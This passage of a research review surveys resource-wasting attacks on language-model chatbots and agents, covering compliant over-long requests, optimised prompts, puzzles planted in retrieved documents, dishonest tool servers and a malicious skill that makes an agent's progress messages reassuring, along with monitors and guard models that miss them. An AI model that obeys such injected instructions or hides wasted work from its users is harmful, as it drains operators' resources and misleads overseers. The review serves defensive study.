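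Garland derives a version of the first bound for this situation. For any group of honest users, the false positive rate is at least the detection rate minus the distance between that group and the attackers. If the shop's detector catches 80% of these attacks, it must wrongly flag at least 75% of thorough customers' conversations, or about 223 of the day's 9,900 honest conversations. These customers may be the closest to buying something. Under the second bound, with a $3 cap, the average attack session can now cost up to $1.15, so $10,000 of damage could take as few as 8,700 sessions.

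Garland developed the argument for AI-writing detection at universities, where some students' writing resembles AI output more than others' does. In Garland's example, 10% of students write within a distance of 0.05 of AI text, so a detector that catches 80% of AI-written essays must wrongly flag at least 7.5% of honest ones on average. Garland presents these numbers as illustrative, and the shop's are too. Estimating the real distance between attacks and honest conversations would require good samples of both, and attackers could change their behaviour afterwards.

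The evidence for the general problem is better. Schnell recounts a 2023 experiment in which Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven AI-text detectors on 91 English essays written by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the essays as AI-generated. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary, the average fell to 11.6%. Several of the detectors relied, directly or indirectly, on how predictable the wording was, and predictable wording tends to appear both in AI text and in the writing of people with a limited vocabulary in a second language.

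Those detectors are old. Schnell describes a later study of detectors built for one exam, and these separated human from ChatGPT essays almost perfectly, with no bias against non-native speakers. A detector's accuracy depends on whose text it checks. A resource-abuse detector that does well on exam questions might do badly on messages from customers furnishing a kitchen.

### Can a classifier work out the purpose?

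To detect an attack that differs from honest use only in its purpose, a classifier has to infer that purpose. From text alone, it can do so only through differences in what people with different purposes tend to write, and the total variation distance already measures those differences. An attacker might boast about the attack, for example, or ask for the same comparison ten times without reacting to the answers. But if an attacker and an honest customer send the same words, the classifier must give both the same score.

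*Let's burn some Tokens!*, the blog post about attacking a shop's chatbot, describes an attack in which each request looks legitimate but the visitor repeats itself a great deal. The post therefore exaggerates when it claims that the attacker "looks exactly like a legitimate user". Its own advice to companies includes watching for unusually long sessions and repetitive questions, which would be pointless if the resemblance were exact.

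Unlike an essay detector, a chatbot can also ask questions. Schnell compares a detector reading a finished essay with the interrogator in Alan Turing's imitation game, who can choose each question based on the last answer. The shop's chatbot is more like the interrogator. Before it compares 30 washing machines, it could ask how much space the customer has and how much they want to spend. Most people who want a washing machine would be glad to narrow the list, so a visitor who kept refusing would start to look unusual. An attacker could give plausible answers, perhaps with the help of another language model. But comparing four machines takes less computation than comparing 30, so answering like an honest customer would reduce the damage.

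### Can an operator add "resource abuse" to the list?

An operator can add a category for resource abuse. NVIDIA's newer classifier already accepts rules written in plain language, and Sivaroopan and colleagues built a detector by giving a language model descriptions and examples of known attacks. Their detector scored 100 on the fluent requests where the general harm filter scored 87.6. A third method scored between 96 and 99 on machine-made gibberish but only 36.5 on those fluent requests. It measured perplexity, which is how hard a text is for a language model to predict, and fluent requests are easy to predict.

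So the weak claim describes filters with their current lists, which operators can change. Wording the new category is harder. A ban on "requests meant to waste resources" requires the classifier to judge purpose. A ban on requests for more than 5,000 words is easy to apply, but like any fixed limit, it catches some honest users and misses attackers who stay just under it. With the new rule, some attacks that were compliant now break a content rule, and the strong claim then applies to whatever the rule still permits.

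Text filtering can still help defend against these attacks. *PD³F* (2025), which proposes a defence against resource attacks, includes input filtering as one way to stop them, along with generation controls, request scheduling and system isolation. But a stricter filter brings its own risk. Feiglin and colleagues cite research showing that attackers can deliberately trigger a safety filter's false positives to block honest requests and so deny service.

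### Are absurdly large requests recognisable?

Many published attacks use requests for things that hardly anyone would want. In *NaturalSloth*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) collected ordinary-sounding instructions that set impractical and meaningless tasks, and found that they reliably made a wide range of models write far too much. Existing defences had significant limitations against them. But a person reading such a request could often tell that the result would be useless, and a detector could probably learn to do the same. Honest users seldom ask for meaningless work, so these requests may be very different from honest ones, and the strong claim hardly applies to them.

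A request can use a lot of computing power without being absurd. Feiglin and colleagues found that unaltered, everyday-sounding prompts could also produce very long output. A request for 1,000 exercises is large, but a teacher might well want them. Experiments would have to show how often models refuse such requests or shorten their answers. A refusal would limit the computing power used, even if nobody had decided whether the request was an attack.

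The attack paper *ReasoningBomb* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the attacker's prompts comply with content policies, and treats detection as a statistical test between honest and attack traffic. It uses a different measure of distance but reaches a similar conclusion, that an attacker who wants to avoid detection must keep both the prompts and the replies close to honest ones. When the aim is a long reply, the reply is harder to keep close than the prompt.

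### The answer depends on what the detector receives

The total variation distance between attacks and honest traffic depends on what data the detector receives. Suppose every message in a 40-turn attack on the shop is one that honest customers send just as often. If the detector receives one message at a time, the distance is zero, and its detection rate can't exceed its false positive rate. Now suppose the attacker sends the same messages, but the detector receives whole conversations, and only 1% of honest ones reach 40 turns. A rule that flags 40-turn conversations catches every attack with a false positive rate of 1%, so the distance is at least 0.99.

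Schnell writes, "Changing the observation therefore changes the experiment." Adding data can never make the best possible detector worse, since it could ignore the extra data. But the extra data may not help if attackers also match honest users in it.

The shop's attacker could respond to the new rule by stopping after five turns, as most customers do. The rule would then catch nothing, but each conversation would cost the shop 12 cents instead of $3.04, assuming no caching. The attacker would need about 26 short conversations to match the cost of one long one. No single transcript would look unusual, but a visitor who opened 26 conversations in a day would, if the shop could tell that they all came from the same person. Even a small difference in how attackers write can become detectable across many samples, as *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) showed for AI-written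 text. Whether a compliant attack has a signature can therefore depend on whether the detector receives a message, a conversation or a month of account records.

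## Experiments with ordinary requests that produce very long answers

Researchers send models enormous but permitted requests and count the tokens in the replies to see how often the models refuse or cut their answers short.

### Nine kinds of plain request

Feiglin and colleagues ran such a test, BenchOverflow, on nine models. They had GPT-4o write more than 300 requests in each of nine categories and used 100 from each. Every model answered each request four times, for 3,600 replies per model. For comparison, each model also gave 400 replies to 100 ordinary prompts from OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations with assistants.

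The models were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 version of Claude Sonnet, and six small open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. Their only standing instruction was to be a helpful assistant, and the software cut off replies at 5,000 tokens.

All nine kinds made replies longer than ordinary prompts did, but to different degrees:

- Replies reached the limit most often when the request named a very large number of words or items, or asked for text that takes up unusually many tokens.
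- Many replies were also very long when the request was to reproduce a whole published text, to continue without end, or to list things and then expand on each one.
- The increase was more moderate for requests to convert a text to another format, list everything in a vast category, act out a scene between characters, or explain a procedure step by step.

Feiglin and colleagues measured how many replies passed 1,000, 3,000 and 5,000 tokens. Most kinds of request often produced replies over 1,000 tokens. Fewer kinds regularly produced replies over 3,000, and the two in the first group dominated at 5,000. The paper shows the exact rates in a colour chart. A machine-written summary of the study lists some of them, though it may contain errors. According to the summary, when requests stated a length, 69% of Claude Sonnet's replies reached 5,000 tokens, compared with 63% of GPT-5's and 40% of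 Llama 3.2 3B's. When requests asked for token-heavy text, about 76% of GPT-5's replies passed 3,000 tokens, compared with 39% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's. Almost no replies to ordinary prompts reached 5,000.

The paper also says that replies to ordinary prompts rarely passed any of the three marks. For GPT-5, that can't be true of the lowest mark, 1,000 tokens, because its replies to ordinary prompts averaged 1,933. No reply could exceed 5,000 tokens, so at least 23% must have passed 1,000 to produce that average. Hidden reasoning, which OpenAI counts as output tokens, probably explains the high average.

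GPT-5's long ordinary replies also reduce its amplification, the cost of an attacked request divided by the cost of a comparable normal one. Claude Sonnet's ordinary replies averaged 310 tokens, so a 5,000-token reply uses about 16 times as many output tokens. For GPT-5 the ratio is only 2.6. Both ratios would be higher without the limit, which cut off replies that might have been much longer.

At an illustrative price of $15 per million output tokens, a 5,000-token reply costs 7.5 cents, so an attacker would need about 133,000 of them to cost an operator $10,000. If each reply were 128,000 tokens long, the most that GPT-6 Astra can write in one reply, about 5,200 would cost the same amount.

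An attacker who found a request that produced a very long answer could usually rely on it to do so again. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet, both Gemma models and Qwen3 4B mostly wrote about the same amount each time they answered the same request. The 5,000-token limit probably exaggerates this consistency, since replies that would have run to 6,000 and 20,000 tokens both count as 5,000. The other four models sometimes varied by more than 1,000 tokens between attempts. Results carried over less well from one model to another. The two Llama models tended to write at length in response to the same requests, with a correlation of about 0.7, but the correlation between the two Gemma models was only 0.23.

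### What the models refused

Feiglin and colleagues had another model, GPT-5-mini, label each reply as a refusal or not. Their definition of refusal included evasions and partial answers, so a reply that gave a formula because the full list would be too long counted as a refusal. The labelling model received each reply without the request, but human reviewers who checked 100 of its labels mostly agreed with them.

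| Refusals, % of replies | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Range for six open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 1.0–5.0 |
| Acting out a scene | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.0–1.3 |
| Listing and expanding | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.0–24.3 |
| Step-by-step explanation | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.3 | 0.0–9.8 |
| Reproducing a whole text | 5.0 | 80.5 | 33.1 | 30.0–62.3 |
| Converting the format | 6.0 | 39.3 | 28.5 | 14.0–69.5 |
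| Continuing without end | 10.0 | 8.3 | 3.8 | 1.0–8.8 |
| A stated, very large length | 10.0 | 28.0 | 58.8 | 12.0–82.0 |
| Token-heavy text | 12.0 | 36.3 | 6.8 | 17.0–61.0 |
| Everything in a vast category | 73.0 | 88.3 | 76.8 | 45.0–92.8 |

GPT-5 refused 1% of the role-play requests and 1% of the requests to list and expand, compared with 3% of ordinary prompts. The difference, four refusals in 400 compared with 12 in 400, is too small to show that GPT-5 is less likely to refuse the larger requests. But there was no sign that GPT-5, Claude Sonnet or Gemini was more likely to refuse them. Honest users routinely make similar requests, such as for a story with several characters or a list with a paragraph on each item.

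By contrast, GPT-5 refused 73% of the requests to list everything in a vast category. Many of those lists are too long for any model to finish. GPT-5 seems to refuse impossible requests much more readily than ones that merely use a lot of computation. It refused only 10% of the requests for a stated length, which were among the most effective at producing long replies. Other models refused those more often, including Qwen3 4B, which refused 82%.

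Claude Sonnet refused about 80% of the requests to reproduce whole texts and GPT-5 only 5%, probably because the two models treat copyright differently. This category was meant to cover works in the public domain, but its examples include Martin Luther King's "I Have a Dream" speech, which is still under copyright. A filter that covers intellectual property might justifiably block that request, so not every request in BenchOverflow would count as part of an attack that breaks no content rule.

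Refusals weren't always short. Refusals to list everything in a category often stayed under 1,000 tokens. But when the request was for a stated length or for token-heavy text, several models, including GPT-5, wrote close to 5,000 tokens in replies that the labelling model still counted as refusals. Some of these replies contained long explanations or moral commentary, and others contained part of the task. Feiglin and colleagues often saw the model apologise that the task would take too long, offer a short version, and then write several thousand tokens. The definition of a refusal was broad enough to include some long partial answers, but the operator pays for the tokens either way. An operator testing how well a model resists such requests should therefore count tokens as well as refusals.

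The researchers left the providers' safety filters at their default settings for the three commercial models, but GPT-5 refused at most 12% of each kind of request, except requests to list everything. This fits the weak claim about text filters, that a filter for prohibited content would not be expected to stop permitted requests.

The results may not apply to the appliance shop. The test covered single requests to a general assistant, while a shop would tell its chatbot to discuss appliances, which might lead it to decline to write a play. But Chipotle's ordering chatbot wrote code for strangers, so operators can't rely on a narrow role to prevent off-topic answers.

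### What machine optimisation adds

Chen and colleagues, who presented NaturalSloth at the ACL language-processing conference in July 2026, concluded that attackers often don't need specially constructed text, although much of the earlier research assumed they would. The researchers started with requests that people had selected, then had several AI agents write more and vary them. Combining these requests with jailbreak techniques made the replies even longer, but doing so may also give a text filter something to detect.

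Researchers have published several attacks that generate the input automatically. *Crabs* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) introduced AutoDoS, in which language models write and revise a long, fluent request. The researchers tested it on 11 models, including GPT-4o and members of the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. Replies were typically more than 20 times as long as replies to normal requests, and often reached the model's maximum length.

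AutoDoS drew clearly longer replies from 2024 models than simpler requests did. Zhang and colleagues compared it with five methods from *Denial-of-Service Poisoning Attacks on Large Language Models* (Gao, Pang and colleagues, 2024), such as asking a model to count or to repeat something. On GPT-4o-mini, those methods produced average replies of 112 to 3,395 tokens, while AutoDoS reached 16,384.

*ThinkTrap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that uses an automated search to find 20-token inputs that produce long replies. On four of the eight models tested, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, the search used about 10,000 tokens to find an input whose reply reached the test's 4,096-token limit. The search cost around 10 cents on Gemini and two cents on DeepSeek-R1. The inputs usually worked only on the model they were made for or on closely related ones. Inputs made for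 one DeepSeek model mostly produced fewer than 800 tokens on unrelated models.

The largest increase comes from Chatter Attack, which puts a short machine-made string before an ordinary question and leads the model to repeatedly express doubt about its own reasoning. *Chatter Attack* (Miao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested this on school maths problems. A DeepSeek reasoning model with 7 billion parameters normally used 424 tokens per problem but used 13,346 under attack, 31.5 times as many. Its accuracy also fell from 99% to 70%, largely because it often ran out of tokens before giving an answer. Token use rose much less on two larger models, 7.8-fold on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and 3.3-fold on QwQ-32B.

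These increases aren't directly comparable with BenchOverflow's, because Chatter Attack allowed replies of up to 16,384 tokens and used a set of short maths problems as its baseline. *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compared plain requests with optimised attacks more directly, on one newer open model, Qwen3-8B. The plain requests produced replies about as long as those from the optimised attacks, but the inputs were much shorter and cost 100 to 500 times less to prepare. An attacker who can simply ask for something long may therefore not need optimisation, though it still matters for turning a small maths question into a long reply.

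### Overthinking and unbounded drift

The 2026 survey by Zhang and colleagues divides excessive replies into two types. In overthinking, the reply stays on the task and ends normally but contains far more than the user needs. In unbounded drift, the model strays from the task, fails to stop normally, or both, and often repeats itself in a loop.

Suppose a customer asks the shop's chatbot which of three washing machines is quietest. A model that overthinks might write 4,000 tokens on how manufacturers measure noise and how each motor works before naming a machine and stopping. A model that drifts might name the machine in its first sentence, then repeat that sentence with small changes until it reaches the token cap. Both replies could be the same length, so length alone doesn't distinguish them. One type can also turn into the other, and the survey then classifies the attack by whichever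 type does more to prolong the reply.

Drift tends to make the text repetitive. A model predicts each token from the context, so once the context contains a repeated passage, another repetition becomes more likely. The survey describes research showing that this effect grows as the repetitions accumulate. A program can check for repetition by counting how often the same four-token sequences recur, or by compressing the text, because repetitive text compresses very well.

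Overthinking leaves no obvious repetition to detect, since every paragraph can be new and relevant. Miao and colleagues tried a detector that flagged a reply if more than half of its four-token sequences were repeats, or if it compressed to less than a tenth of its size. It caught fewer than 5% of Chatter Attack replies, in which the model kept working through the same points in different words. Li and colleagues had a similar result when they tested a repetition detector against ThinkTrap. The server survived a few dozen attack requests before failing, and checking every reply slowed the service from the start.

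The survey classifies both AutoDoS and ThinkTrap as overthinking. ThinkTrap is a less obvious fit, because Li and colleagues say the model may enter a "perpetual thinking loop", which sounds more like drift. Many of the plain requests in BenchOverflow don't fit the category neatly either. If a user asks for 1,000 exercises and receives 1,000 different exercises, the excess length comes entirely from the request, not from anything unnecessary the model added. A repetition detector would have even less to find in that reply than in one produced by overthinking.

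### Delays for other users

Long replies always use computing power but only sometimes make other users wait. In the most severe result, reported by Li and colleagues, five to ten ThinkTrap requests a minute on private servers cut throughput (the tokens a server produces per second) to as little as 1% of normal. Response times rose up to 100-fold, and the service sometimes failed completely.

A small number of attack requests can overload a system because they pile up. In one test on four consumer graphics cards, ten attack requests arrived each minute and each took about four minutes to process. At that rate, about 40 run at once. They slow one another down, so each takes longer to finish and more accumulate. After about 80 requests, the cards ran out of memory and many requests failed.

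That test ran the model with Transformers, a general-purpose library for using language models, rather than software designed to serve many users. Wang and colleagues found that such software makes a large difference. An older server might process requests in fixed groups and wait for the longest reply to finish before starting the next group. With continuous batching, a waiting request takes the place of any reply that finishes, so short requests don't wait for long ones. In their tests on vLLM, a widely used serving program, existing attacks often left other users' waiting time nearly unchanged, even when they made up a large share of the traffic.

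AutoDoS's best-known result, reported in *Crabs* by Zhang and colleagues, is a more than 250-fold increase in response time on one model, from 0.6 seconds to 147. That figure compares attack requests with normal ones, so it mostly shows how long the attacker waits for a very long reply.

Continuous batching doesn't remove the memory limit. Wang and colleagues designed a different attack that targets the server's memory and made other users wait 20 to 280 times longer for the first token than existing attacks did. Ordinary long requests can contribute to the same problem if enough of them arrive together.

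Miao and colleagues measured a case between these extremes. They sent about 20 requests a minute, one in ten of them an attack, to a vLLM server with one data-centre processor. The average wait for the first token rose from 22 to 40 milliseconds, and the speed of each reply fell from 79 to 60 tokens per second. Few people would notice either change, but the number of requests in progress rose from about two to 17, leaving the operator much less spare capacity. A few requests a minute can therefore cripple a small or poorly configured server, and even the operator of a well-run server may lose money without users noticing a problem.

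### Why fluent requests pass a perplexity filter

A perplexity filter runs each message through a language model, which gives every token a probability based on the tokens before it. For a message of N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N:

perplexity = exp(−(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N)

A message has a perplexity of 10 if every token has a probability of one in ten, and 1,000 if every token has a probability of one in a thousand, as might happen with gibberish. A filter with a threshold of 200 would pass the first message and block the second.

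Machine-made strings often look like gibberish, which the perplexity method in the SHIELD tests caught easily. Miao and colleagues' filter worked less well against a version of Chatter Attack. It reduced the number of requests in progress from 17.4 to 11.0. The normal level was 2.2, so the filter removed only about 42% of the excess load.

Perplexity may stay low partly because the string is short and an ordinary question follows it. If a message has 20 gibberish tokens with a probability of one in a thousand each and 80 normal ones with a probability of one in ten each, the perplexity of the whole message is only about 25. A filter could avoid this dilution by scoring short stretches of text separately, but it might then flag honest customers who paste in a serial number or an error code.

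Researchers disagree about whether perplexity filters can stop AutoDoS, whose requests are fluent. Zhang and colleagues tested their attack against three defences, including a perplexity filter, and reported that it could get past existing defences. Wang and colleagues consider AutoDoS prompts vulnerable to perplexity filters because the prompts are very long and rigidly structured. Those features would make the prompts easy to catch by their length, but they are a weaker reason to expect high perplexity, since well-structured text is usually easy for a language model to predict.

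Plain requests pose a more basic problem, because perplexity measures how surprising the wording is, not how much work the request involves. Requests for 10 and 1,000 algebra exercises may differ by a single token. Suppose that, in a 20-token message, the filter's model assigns "1,000" one-twentieth the probability of "10". The perplexity rises by only 16%, while the reply could be 100 times as long. This helps explain the perplexity method's poor score on fluent requests in the SHIELD tests. Lowering the threshold wouldn't help much, since it would mostly catch people who make spelling mistakes or write in a language the filter's model handles poorly.

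### Newer models

Developers have since replaced most of the models in these experiments. BenchOverflow and the papers on AutoDoS, ThinkTrap and Chatter Attack did not test GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. The newest model in those four studies is DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters. Miao and colleagues tested it with a version of Chatter Attack that needs no access to the model's internals.

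| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, average tokens per reply | Normal | Under attack | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 240 | 2,860 | 11.9 times |
| Computer tasks (Terminal Bench 2.0) | 5,980 | 15,316 | 2.6 times |
| Expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 3,267 | 10,577 | 3.2 times |
| Professional work (GDPval) | 1,888 | 5,703 | 3.0 times |

So the attack still works on a large recent model, though it doesn't make replies 31.5 times longer. The ratios are a poor guide to the damage. School maths has by far the highest ratio but adds only about 2,600 tokens per reply. The computer tasks have the lowest ratio but add more than 9,300, because their replies are normally long. An operator whose chatbot does demanding work could therefore lose more than a simple help desk, even if the ratio is smaller.

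These inputs are machine-made, so the table doesn't show how DeepSeek-V4-Pro would respond to a plain request for something enormous. Newer models may be more exposed. Li and colleagues failed to attack many early models, such as Llama 2, and attributed this to the models' inability to write long replies. Current models can write much more, and users value them partly because they finish long tasks. Training could also make models less exposed. In BenchOverflow, Gemma 2 9B, released in 2024, refused 78% of the requests that specified a very large length, while the newer and far more capable GPT-5 refused 10%. Feiglin and colleagues suggest that Google's training favoured rejecting exaggerated demands, while OpenAI's penalised long answers less.

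## Hidden costs in reasoning and tool use

A short reply can cost as much as a very long one if the model also generates hidden reasoning or calls tools. Suppose a customer asks the appliance shop's chatbot whether a washing machine will fit a 60 cm gap. The chatbot says yes in 30 tokens, which cost about a twentieth of a cent at an illustrative price of $15 per million output tokens. But the model may have written 8,000 reasoning tokens first, adding 12 cents, or sent several long requests to the shop's stock database. None of this appears in the conversation, so a filter that checks messages and replies receives only a polite question and a correct answer.

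### Puzzles planted in documents

Many chatbots look up web pages or company documents and add them to the context before answering. In *OverThink*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) planted harmless but laborious puzzles in such documents, with instructions to solve them. When a user asked an ordinary question, the model worked on the puzzle in its reasoning, then answered without mentioning the puzzle.

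The main test used 100 questions from each of two collections: SQuAD, which has short passages, and FreshQA, which the researchers paired with long Wikipedia articles. These are the averages for OpenAI's o1 model:

| | SQuAD, normal | SQuAD, attacked | FreshQA, normal | FreshQA, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning tokens | 162 | 7,435 | 565 | 7,146 |
| Tokens in the answer | 32 | 44 | 73 | 68 |
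| Correct answers | 100% | 100% | 91% | 95% |

The puzzle added about 7,000 reasoning tokens on both datasets, a 46-fold increase on SQuAD and a 13-fold increase on FreshQA. The SQuAD ratio is higher because those questions normally need little reasoning. At o1's prices at the time, the average cost of a SQuAD question rose from 1.4 cents to 46 cents, and more than 99% of the tokens the model wrote were hidden from the user. With an automatically refined version of the planted text, reasoning on FreshQA grew 18-fold and every answer was still correct, but that test had only five questions.

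In a revised version of the paper, Kumar and colleagues extended the tests to nine models and harder questions, and accuracy fell more than in the original tests. On murder mysteries, o1 fell only from 74% to 72%, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 80% to 66%. Newer models also used more tokens under attack. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, used about 3,900 reasoning tokens, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet used 1,710.

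The attack also worked on coding agents, which read project files as they write programs. A puzzle planted in those files raised OpenCode's reasoning from 722 tokens to as many as 9,175. Claude Code's reasoning rose much less, but its other output went from 2,495 tokens to as many as 10,545. Agents sometimes wrote extra files to work on the puzzles. Every finished program passed its tests, so a customer who checked only the program would have found nothing wrong.

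An operator can try to remove the puzzle before the model reads the retrieved text. Kumar and colleagues had GPT-4o cut everything from the text that the question didn't need. On the five FreshQA questions, this brought the amount of reasoning o1 did back to normal or below, and every answer was still correct. On a collection that includes the murder mysteries, the same defence reduced accuracy from 60% to 40% or less for one form of the attack and to zero for another. This is probably because o1 already knew many of the FreshQA answers, while a mystery depends on details that the filter may remove.

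### Puzzles sent by the user

An attacker can also send a puzzle directly, without planting anything. For ReasoningBomb, Liu and colleagues trained a model to write short, fluent puzzles that make other models reason at length. Eight reasoning models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3, generated an average of 19,263 reasoning tokens in response to the puzzles.

The size of that increase depends on what honest users ask. The attack used about 16 times the 1,222 tokens that simple factual questions used, but only 1.6 times the 12,338 that mathematics competition problems used. The paper also reports an "amplification ratio" of 287, which is output tokens divided by input tokens, so it doesn't mean that an attack costs 287 times as much to serve as a normal request.

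Liu and colleagues tested two detectors on attacks against the open model Qwen3-32B. The input detector flagged a message if it failed a perplexity filter or GPT-4o classified it as intended to cause excessive reasoning. The output detector used GPT-4o to evaluate the first 2,000 tokens of output.

| Share flagged | Input detector | Output detector | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple factual questions (honest) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
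| Competition mathematics (honest) | 0% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| ReasoningBomb | 0.2% | 1.3% | 1.6% |
| Puzzles from a similar model without the training | 2.2% | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| OverThink's puzzles | 10.0% | 2.0% | 10.0% |
| AutoDoS | 100% | 13.3% | 100% |

The two detectors flagged ReasoningBomb only half a percentage point more often than genuine competition problems, so they were useless for telling the two apart. A better detector might succeed, because neither of these counted tokens and the output detector received only about the first tenth of the attacked replies, which averaged 19,698 tokens. Liu and colleagues limited the output check because waiting for the full reply would defeat its purpose.

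The special training seems to have made the puzzles draw longer outputs without making them harder to detect. Puzzles from the model without it drew about 12,200 tokens of output on average, compared with 18,759 for those from the trained model, and the detectors rarely flagged either. A fluent puzzle is an ordinary thing to send a general assistant, but the appliance shop's chatbot could decline it as off-topic.

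*ExtendAttack* disguised characters in an ordinary request so that the model had to decode them before answering. This made o3's replies to programming problems more than 2.5 times as long, with similar accuracy. However, the disguised text looks unusual, so an input filter could detect it.

Liu and colleagues also simulated the effect on a server. When one request in ten was an attack and replies could reach about 32,000 tokens, the attacks used 64% of the computing time, and the number of legitimate requests completed per minute fell by half. This is close to a worst case, because the simulated server handled one request at a time and the legitimate requests were all short factual questions.

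### A tool that keeps asking for more

Agents can do even more work out of the user's sight than reasoning models, because they act in a loop. The model writes a request to a tool, such as a stock database, reads the result, and then either answers the user or makes another request. A reply-length limit applies to each step separately, so an agent that makes six requests can write up to six times that limit before the user sees an answer.

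Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Max Tokens*, exploited this with a dishonest tool server, the program that supplies a tool to the agent. They left the tool's function alone and changed only the text the agent read. The server withheld its result until the agent had made several calls, each padded with a long stretch of filler, and then returned the correct result. They tested six models on two benchmarks, ToolBench and BFCL. On ToolBench, the results were:

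| Model | Output tokens, honest server | Output tokens, dishonest server | Increase | Success, honest server | Success, dishonest server |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 260 | 81,830 | 315 times | 98.1% | 96.2% |
| Qwen-3-32B | 638 | 65,273 | 102 times | 94.6% | 80.5% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 634 | 63,694 | 100 times | 95.0% | 83.1% |
| Mistral Large | 127 | 61,354 | 483 times | 90.8% | 81.2% |
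| Llama-DeepSeek-70B | 197 | 65,546 | 333 times | 86.6% | 78.9% |
| Seed-32B | 1,298 | 85,037 | 66 times | 90.4% | 84.3% |

The largest increase came from Mistral Large on BFCL, where output rose 658-fold, from 87 tokens to 57,255. But this was still the smallest output among the 12 attacked tests, and would cost 86 cents at $15 per million tokens. Seed-32B's output on the same benchmark rose only 95-fold but would cost $1.35.

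Llama-3.3-70B's success rate on ToolBench barely changed with the dishonest server, but in the other 11 tests the rate was between 5.5 and 19 points lower. The rates with and without the dishonest server don't measure quite the same thing, because with it a query counted as a success only if the agent both answered correctly and wrote at length. Some of the queries that didn't count may have been answered correctly without the extra text.

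The attack also slowed down other users. A legitimate workload running on the same machine lost about half its speed on average, because the long exchanges took up 35% to 74% of the memory the server uses to store intermediate results, compared with less than 1% normally.

### Why a real agent wasted less

Zhou and colleagues ran their tests in a simulator, on tasks that needed only one tool. In *Clawdrain*, Dong, Feng and Wang (2026) tried a similar attack on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that people run on their own computers and extend with add-ons called skills. They installed a malicious skill and asked the agent, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, for the latest BBC headline.

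| Skill | Output tokens | Total context tokens | Delivered the headline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 425 | 28,000 | Yes |
| Dishonest, mild demands | 14,000 | 125,000 | Yes |
| Dishonest, medium demands | 14,000 | 190,000 | Yes |
| Dishonest, heavy demands | 28,000 | 249,000 | No |

Dong and colleagues report amplification of about six, seven and nine times, although their token counts give only 4.5 for the mild version. Part of the gap between these figures and 658 comes from the choice of measure. Dong and colleagues compared total context, which is 28,000 tokens even for a normal request, while Zhou and colleagues compared output tokens. Measured in output tokens, Clawdrain's increase is about 33-fold in the two successful runs and 66-fold in the failed one, which is roughly the low end of the simulator's range.

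Dong and colleagues give other reasons for the difference. They demanded at most 1,000 filler items per call in the successful runs, compared with up to 15,000 in the simulator. After making mistakes in the filler twice, the agent also wrote a one-line program to produce it, which reduced each later call from about 1,000 output tokens to about 30. An agent in the simulator couldn't have done this, because it could use only the dishonest tool.

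Access to other tools made the failed run use more resources. The agent concluded that the skill was faulty, then tried the legitimate skill, searched the web, shut down stuck processes and retried the original service. It spent more than 11 minutes on this and never delivered the headline, while the medium version had finished in under two. A study that counts only successful attacks can miss some of those that use the most resources. Clawdrain's evidence is thin because it covers one model, one question and apparently a single run of each version.

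Whether anyone would notice depends on how the agent reports its work. In a chat app such as Telegram, OpenClaw displays every tool call, including the filler, and an attentive user would soon become suspicious. Its terminal display shows only short progress messages, and the dishonest skill included instructions to make these reassuring. When OpenClaw runs a task on a schedule, nobody may be watching. Dong and colleagues cite a case in which badly configured automations used 5.7 million tokens overnight with no attacker involved.

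OpenClaw also incurs a less visible cost by sending the description of every enabled skill to the model with each request, whether or not the agent uses that skill. At $3 per million input tokens, a 10,000-token description would add three cents to every uncached request. Dong and colleagues identify this as a possible attack but do not measure it.

### Checking the outcome and checking the process

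Most of these attacks would pass a check of the outcome, meaning the final answer or the finished program. The obvious response is to check the process as well, including the reasoning, the tool calls and the tools' replies. Zhou and colleagues tested several defences against their tool attack, and some of them had access to the whole process:

| Defence | What it examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
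| Perplexity filter | The user's question and the tool's first reply | Scores of 11–15, well below the thresholds of 39–94 |
| Self-monitoring | The model's own behaviour | Flagged under 3%, usually close to 0% |
| Qwen-Guard-3 | The full record of the exchange | Flagged under 3% |
| Llama-Guard-3 | The full record of the exchange | Flagged under 3% |
| Caps on tokens and tool calls | Running totals | Limited the cost but identified no attacks |

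The two guard models received every step of the exchange but missed nearly all the attacks, because they label text as safe or unsafe and a request for more filler contains nothing unsafe. The researchers also tried self-monitoring, in which they prompted the model to consider whether it should stop. This failed because the server had presented the filler as a required part of the procedure, so the model had no obvious reason to stop.

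To catch this attack, a process monitor needs to compare the work done with the work the task should take. If a stock lookup normally takes one call and 200 tokens, six calls and 60,000 tokens are suspicious even if the text is harmless. Zhou and colleagues recommend this kind of comparison with normal behaviour. It would also catch a faulty tool or agent, which an operator would want to stop too.

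Kumar and colleagues found that Llama Guard and two commercial detectors flagged none of OverThink's puzzles, but the same kinds of guard model often flagged them in Zhou and colleagues' tests. An important difference is that Zhou and colleagues moved the puzzle from a retrieved document into the user's message and gave the guards the full record, including whatever the model wrote about the puzzle.

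Kumar and colleagues propose using a small model to check the reasoning for signs of unrelated work. If a shop builds its chatbot on OpenAI's models, only OpenAI could run this check, because it doesn't release the reasoning.

### Are these compliant attacks?

ReasoningBomb meets the definition of a compliant attack if the operator's rules allow puzzles. OverThink, *Beyond Max Tokens* and Clawdrain don't, because the user sincerely wants the answer and someone else has tampered with a document or tool. These attacks are prompt injections that waste resources.

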